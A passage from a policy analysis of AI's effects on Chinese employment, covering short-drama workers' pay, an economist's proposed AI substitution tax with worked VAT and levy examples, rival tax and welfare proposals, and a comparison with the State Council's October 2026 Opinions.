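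The work seldom resembles a standard job. In the Peking University study, extras earned 80 to 150 yuan a day in 2025 and supporting actors 600 to 1,500, while a few leads could earn 20,000 or more. In China Daily's *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy*, a young actor in Jiangxi says she works about ten days a month for 5,000 to 6,000 yuan. Actors and crew in Hengdian described working 18 to 20 hours a day. 张 and colleagues call employment relations in the industry loose and recommend social insurance that continues from one project to the next, which suggests that many workers now have gaps in their coverage. It is unclear how pay compares with the same posts on long series, but 侯 writes that short dramas pay poorly and that actors who move into them struggle to return.

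Young people get many of the jobs, as Jiang said. Zhengzhou has almost 40,000 short-drama workers, and 70 percent of them are under 30, according to People's Daily. One director there left a crew of more than 30 people in February and now makes AI dramas as a one-person company. A larger firm supplies scripts, computing power and distribution to about a hundred such companies. Its head insists that they are independent businesses, not temporary workers, which means their owners have no employer to share the cost of their insurance.

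It is harder to believe that an audience of a few thousand provides much income. The 2025 market of 100 billion yuan, divided among the 851 million users that 正面连接 reports for May 2026, comes to about 118 yuan per user a year. If each user finished only one drama a week, 5,000 viewers would bring in about 11,000 yuan, which the platform, the writer and the maker would share. The two-hour AI drama in the CNN report cost 15,000 yuan to produce. A drama can earn more than the average, and somebody working alone may spend less, but most makers would earn very little from an audience of this size.

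Makers can also sell their work to a client for a fixed fee, but cheap tools make it easier for competitors to enter the market. Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student with an AI production start-up, told McCarthy and Joyce Jiang that clients paid 1,000 yuan per minute of video when the team began in April and had since offered as little as 150. A 22-year-old film student in 紫牛新闻's *最好的时代* (2026) usually earns over 10,000 yuan for an AI-made advertisement or company video, but she gave up a short-drama project because repeated generation and corrections cost too much.

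A few companies can still take much of the money even when producers bypass the big studios. Besides its two apps and its video generator, ByteDance has a library of novels that producers can adapt, so it can earn from a drama at several stages.

### Benefits that GDP does not count

At the Hongqiao Forum, Jiang made a broader case for AI, saying that it brings ordinary consumers into cultural and creative activities that people with high incomes or a good education used to dominate. She also cited conveniences such as booking tickets oneself instead of at a counter, or reading free information online instead of subscribing to a newspaper. She argued that these gains deserve the same respect as growth, even though GDP does not capture them.

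Economists call such a gain consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its actual price. Someone who would have paid 5 yuan for a drama but watches it free gains 5 yuan of surplus, which nobody receives as a wage. Both conveniences Jiang cites probably eliminate jobs, since self-service booking needs fewer ticket clerks and a newspaper with fewer subscribers can pay fewer staff.

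Short dramas can work in the same way. In the Xi'an producer's example, AI saves about 300,000 yuan, roughly what the actors used to earn. That saving may give viewers more free dramas, but the actors lose their pay. Jiang also told the forum that AI awakens hidden demand, and extra spending could create jobs elsewhere. The number of jobs depends on what people buy and how much labour it takes to provide it.

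The same distinction applies to creative work. A retired teacher who makes a drama for friends can now do what once required a crew. Jiang is right to value that, but the work becomes employment only if someone pays for it.

### New occupations on the official list

An official said on 3 November that China's planning agency wants to add "model trainer" and "data annotator" to the national classification of occupations (祝, 2026, *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措*). Trainers adjust models for particular uses, and annotators label the data that models learn from. Jiang does not appear to have discussed either occupation in her 2026 speeches. In October she said more generally that the government encourages the use of AI to create new jobs.

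An occupation on the list has a standard name and description, which authorities can use to set skill standards and colleges can use to design matching courses and certificates. In 2025 the human resources ministry recognised "generative AI animation maker", an occupation that includes card-pullers. But people often do a job before it has an official name, and companies do not have to hire anyone once it has one.

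Recruitment figures are more useful, but only if the starting number is given. People's Daily cites a 179 percent rise in demand for AI video editors in the year to June 2026. That could mean a rise from 1,000 vacancies to 2,790 or from 10,000 to 27,900, and neither would show how many other jobs were lost. China Daily (2026) describes one of the new "AI content creators" working alone at a computer in a Shanghai film studio, with no camera or lighting crew.

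## Taxes, social protection and training

Laid-off workers such as clerks may be unable to get the new jobs. Jiang calls this problem a blocked re-employment interface. In June and October she proposed more support for these workers and changes to the taxes employers face when choosing between people and machines.

### Her proposals and her accounts of policy

At the Caixin Summer Summit on 17 June, Jiang said governments should put strong safety nets ahead of simply adding more direct investment in AI, according to Caixin Global's paraphrase. This wording is compatible with continued public investment in AI, but it is unclear whether she would move existing money from AI to safety nets or only give safety nets priority for new money.

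She said the safety nets might include an "AI substitution tax", a levy on replacing workers with AI. At the Fangtang Forum, she suggested exploring a new tax or a compensation fee, and a better balance between the tax burdens on capital and labour, according to Caixin. The report's headline also includes a call for more relief for people who lose their jobs.

In October she concentrated on employers. According to Sina Finance's summary, she said that machines and AI naturally replace labour as technology advances, but that tax rules should favour firms that keep or add staff. Firms that buy equipment can get value-added tax (VAT) refunds and other reductions, she said, whereas firms that take on workers have no stable, institutionalised incentive. In 常's report of the panel, she also asks for taxes that do more to encourage hiring. Neither October account mentions the substitution tax, but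 both are too short to show that she has dropped it.

Her October remark on flexible relief for the unemployed described current policy. So did her statement that the government was stepping up its work on social insurance for people in flexible employment, such as short-drama extras. Her June call for more relief was her own proposal. She appears to support existing policy on flexible workers without proposing a separate scheme.

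### One million yuan on equipment or on wages

Under VAT, a firm collects tax from its customers, subtracts the VAT it has paid its suppliers and sends the rest to the tax office. Suppose a firm with yearly sales of 3 million yuan before VAT spends 1 million yuan on equipment one year and 1 million on wages the next.

The table assumes a VAT rate of 13 percent, which China set for most goods in 2019, and employer social insurance contributions of 25 percent of wages. The contribution rate is a round number because actual rates differ between cities. Jiang's reported remarks include no rates, and a real firm's bill would depend on the current rules.

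| Yuan | Equipment year | Wages year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending before VAT | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| VAT to the supplier | 130,000 | 0 |
| VAT from customers | 390,000 | 390,000 |
| VAT to the tax office | 260,000 | 390,000 |
| Employer contributions | 0 | 250,000 |
| Final cost to the firm | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |

The firm sends the tax office 130,000 yuan less in the equipment year, which is presumably the advantage Jiang has in mind. But it has already paid that 130,000 yuan in VAT to its supplier, so the deduction only prevents the state from taxing the same equipment twice. Including what suppliers pay, the state collects 390,000 yuan in each year. The firm has no VAT to deduct on wages because employees do not charge it any. This is by design, since VAT taxes the value a firm adds to what it buys, and wages are part of that value.

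Refunds matter when a purchase is large compared with sales. If the firm sold only 500,000 yuan of goods in the year it bought the machine, it would collect 65,000 yuan of VAT but pay 130,000 on the machine. It could carry the 65,000 yuan difference forward against later VAT bills or, if it met the conditions, claim it back in cash. A refund helps investment by returning the money sooner, but it does not make the machine cheaper than its pre-tax price.

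The VAT difference alone therefore does not prove a bias against labour. Employer contributions are better evidence, since they add 250,000 yuan to the cost of wages and nothing to the cost of equipment. They fund pensions and medical cover, so they are not purely a tax, but a manager comparing a clerk with an AI agent still has to count them. The "other reductions" in Sina Finance's summary might also support Jiang's case, depending on what they are.

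Equipment is also a poor proxy for AI, because many firms pay for AI agents by subscription. Reducing equipment refunds would make factory robots more expensive without changing the price of those agents.

Cai Fang offers a reason for rewarding employers, as Jiang proposes, that does not depend on VAT. In a June article for the Communist Party newspaper Study Times, translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he argues that replacing workers can bring a firm immediate returns, whereas the returns from creating jobs often go to society and take longer to arrive. He wants public policy to share those later returns in advance.

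Lowering employer contributions would be one way to provide the stable incentive Jiang wants, but the insurance funds would lose income just as she wants them to support more people. The government would then have to make up the difference from other taxes.

An incentive also pays for hiring that would have happened anyway. Suppose a firm with 100 employees plans to grow to 110, but grows to 112 because the government offers a credit of 10,000 yuan for each added employee. The government spends 120,000 yuan and gets two extra jobs.

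### How an AI substitution tax could work

Jiang does not appear to have published a detailed design. She has left open what the government would tax and at what rate, how it would identify replacement, who would pay and where the money would go. The general idea predates her speeches. In Bloomberg's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025), Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center, a government think tank, said scholars in China and elsewhere had floated a "robot tax" to pass some of companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers.

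One option is to tax the technology, for example by charging for each robot or unit of computing power. Officials could meter computing power fairly easily, but a hospital that used AI to check scans without cutting jobs would pay at the same rate as a company that closed its call centre.

A charge for each job removed would be closer to the tax's name, but officials would have to decide which jobs AI removed. If a company installed an AI agent and went from 100 customer-service clerks to 60 over two years by not replacing those who resigned, a fee on dismissals would raise nothing. Many companies would probably avoid the fee this way, since Zhang Dandan's research suggests that Chinese firms prefer freezing recruitment to dismissing staff.

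A charge on any fall in staff numbers would apply to that company, but also to a competitor that lost 40 clerks because its customers left. A start-up that used AI from its first day would pay nothing, because it never employed the clerks. Officials could ask firms to explain each reduction, but firms would then have a reason to blame weak demand.

The rate of the levy depends on whether the government wants revenue or fewer replacements. If a clerk costs 100,000 yuan a year and an AI agent can do the same work for 40,000, a company paying a yearly levy of 20,000 yuan per replaced post still saves 40,000 on each. The government would collect 800,000 yuan a year from 40 lost posts. At 70,000 yuan per post, replacing the clerks would cost more than keeping them, so they would stay and the government would collect nothing. Jiang's remark that replacement is a natural trend suggests that she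 is more interested in paying for the consequences than in preventing it, though she has not said so directly.

The employer is the obvious one to charge, because it decides whether to cut jobs and keeps the staff records. Collecting from a few large AI providers would be simpler, but a provider seldom knows whether a customer has cut jobs, and it would pass the charge on to customers that had not.

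The money could pay for relief, retraining or general public spending. A compensation fee might be easier than a tax to reserve for displaced workers. It might also be easier to introduce, because only China's national legislature can create a new tax. That may be why Jiang mentions both, but the reports do not include her reasons.

### Objections and alternatives

Li Xuhong, deputy head of the Beijing National Accounting Institute, agrees that AI is changing how income divides between labour and capital, but she would improve existing taxes first. In *AI时代税制怎么改？* (2026), an interview with the newspaper China Business Journal, she says taxes on robots or computing power are hard to define and risk raising the cost of innovation. She adds that taxes on AI transactions are difficult to administer, and that officials would struggle to define and value the profits covered by a special AI tax.

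The innovation objection is hard for Jiang to dismiss because she argued in Chengdu that AI would raise productivity in services and support China's growth. A levy high enough to delay adoption would also delay those gains. The delay would do less harm where firms cut staff before AI improves their output, as Cai Fang expects some to do.

Firms might also move the work. If one province tried a levy, a company could run its customer service from another. A national levy would be harder to avoid, but a business with foreign customers could still put an automated service centre abroad. There is no good estimate of how many firms would do this, and the number would depend heavily on the rate.

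Li Xuhong would start by settling how existing taxes apply to model subscriptions, computing services and data sales. She would then improve tax collection on individuals' dividends and share sales, to reach the people who ultimately receive the gains from AI. Any new tax would first have to be shown to be necessary and practical. Her plan could achieve part of the rebalancing between capital and labour that Jiang wants without requiring tax officials to decide why a worker lost a job.

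The economist Luo Zhiheng proposes taxing excess profits that come from AI-related technological monopolies and from replacing labour, according to the AI-generated summary of a June 2026 opinion article in Caixin. He would also give tax incentives to firms that become more efficient without layoffs, which is close to Jiang's October proposal.

If the law treated a 10 percent return on capital as normal, a company that earned 300 million yuan on capital of 1 billion would have an excess profit of 200 million, and a 20 percent levy would raise 40 million. The levy would fall on companies that can afford it, which is an advantage over a charge on every AI user. But if competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, they can replace many workers without earning any excess profit. If Luo's levy treated profits from cutting labour separately, it would also need a test for whether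 a company had replaced workers.

Li Wenlong's *AI加速发展期需构建社会新平衡体系* (2026) combines the two approaches. Li, who heads a digital economy institute in Zhejiang, would tax commercial uses of AI that replace workers on a large scale and earn excess monopoly profits, while giving tax breaks to basic AI research. The revenue would go into a fund for retraining, unemployment support and education. Li thus specifies where the money would go, which Jiang leaves open, but officials would still have to measure both worker replacement and excess profit.

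Li Xuhong's approach looks the most practical while AI's effect on employment remains small. Its main weakness is that better tax collection doesn't guarantee support for displaced workers unless the government also decides to spend more on them.

### Training and more universal benefits

In 2026, Jiang appears to have said little in public about training, and the available accounts of her speeches contain no training plan. The gap is noticeable because she argues that new jobs require completely different knowledge and skills. Relief can support a clerk for a few months, but she has not explained how the clerk would then qualify for a new occupation, who would pay for the course or what the clerk would live on while studying.

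Cai Fang's proposals are much fuller. According to Pekingnology, he wants the government to take the main responsibility for funding both formal education and lifelong training. He also wants longer courses, with no arbitrary limit on how often a worker can attend. He thinks training should go beyond teaching workers to use AI or helping them find their next job quickly, and should also develop abilities that complement AI.

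Training cannot solve the whole problem, partly because, as Cai himself says, it is becoming harder to tell which subject a student should choose or which skills would protect a job. A displaced translator could spend a year learning to edit video and then find that AI had reduced the demand for editors. Cai proposes repeating and updating training, but each attempt takes time and may not lead to a job.

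The same uncertainty leads Jiang to favour more universal benefits. If officials cannot predict who will need help, narrow eligibility rules will exclude people who do. According to 亓, Jiang said at the Bund Summit that it would become harder to tell whether someone's job loss was a personal problem or part of a wider shock, and that protection should cover as many workers as possible.

His June article suggests expanding the minimum living allowance for poor households and raising its payments. He would also move from minimum wages towards living wages, and turn the pension for rural and non-working urban residents into one that all older people receive without having to contribute. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai also calls for changes to household registration, which ties some public services to a person's official home.

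These plans go well beyond Jiang's known proposals. She calls for more relief for people who lose their jobs, whereas Cai's pension would also reach people whose work AI never affected. Broader coverage misses fewer people but costs more. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), Cai argues for devoting a larger share of GDP to social spending and for "distribution first" to support growth, with AI's productivity gains helping to balance the accounts across generations. However, the spending could start before the gains arrive. Li Wenlong warns that overly generous universal support could weaken the incentive to work, and prefers different levels of support for different groups.

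### Comparison with the October 2026 Opinions

The State Council General Office's October 2026 Opinions address some of the same topics as Jiang's speeches but contain no tax measures.

| Subject | Jiang in 2026 | October 2026 Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Public investment in AI | Safety nets should come first | State funds to support AI firms, with no ranking against safety nets |
| Tax on replacing workers | Explore a tax or compensation fee | None |
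| Capital and labour taxes | Find a better balance | None |
| Incentives for employers | Stable tax advantages for keeping or adding staff | Special loans for eligible firms, including AI companies |
| Unemployment relief | Increase it | Job-search help and full, timely payment of insurance benefits under existing rules |
| Flexible workers | Describes government efforts | Support for joining the employees' pension scheme and wider trials of work-injury cover |
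| Training | No known plan | AI courses for graduates, migrant workers, unemployed people and others |
| Unemployment buffer period | No known proposal | Firms to explore one voluntarily |
| Employment risk assessment | No known proposal | Assessment of some AI projects during official review |

The two overlap most on social protection, but the promise on unemployment benefits is modest. Paying insured people on time helps those who already qualify, while a gig worker or new graduate who has not paid into the scheme may get nothing. On pensions, "encourage and support" does not require platforms to contribute, so a flexible worker with an irregular income may still decide joining costs too much.

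The General Office also says the government should make good use of AI's dividends to protect jobs and living standards. Jiang's levy could be one way to do that, but the General Office does not name a source of money in that statement.

During an unemployment buffer period, a firm introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them change jobs. Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026) says the term is appearing in a national policy document for the first time. Three months' notice, for example, would let a clerk look for work while still earning. But the General Office only encourages firms to explore the idea, and sets no minimum period or penalty. A 21st Century Business Herald editorial, *推动实现就业友好型人工智能发展路径* (2026), describes the buffer as requiring advance notice, which is stronger than the official wording. Notice also does little about the problem Jiang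 identified if similar jobs are disappearing elsewhere.

The provisions on risk assessment are firmer but narrower. In fields where the state controls market access, officials reviewing an AI project that could cause a large employment shock must assess that risk at the same time, and the relevant departments must arrange support for workers. In other fields, the document calls for assessments according to local circumstances. An online shop that subscribes to an AI agent would probably never face a formal review. The document does not specify whether officials can reject a project because of the jobs it would remove. Any assessments could produce some of the records needed for a substitution tax.

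The General Office also wants AI introduced first in dangerous jobs and those short of workers, and cautiously in labour-intensive industries. The 21st Century Business Herald describes this as controlling how fast the technology spreads. Slower adoption is already part of official policy in some industries, so it is not by itself a decisive objection to Jiang's tax. A year earlier, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) had encouraged faster adoption across almost the whole economy.

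There is no evidence that Jiang shaped the October document. The General Office dated it 16 October, a week before publishing it and four days before her Bund Summit panel. Her remarks there therefore came too late to affect it and may partly reflect policy that officials had already settled.

Several of the document's main ideas have known origins other than her June speeches, although the speeches came early enough that they could have influenced it. China's five-year plan had already called for AI to create more jobs, as Economic Daily reported in *实现AI与人才供给双向奔赴* (2026). By June, the government's employment plan for 2026–2030 included the phrase "employment-friendly form of development". That month, the city of Changzhou was exploring a system for assessing AI's impact on employment after a member of its political advisory body raised the risk to vulnerable workers, according to The Paper's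 *政协委员关注人工智能对就业影响* (2026).
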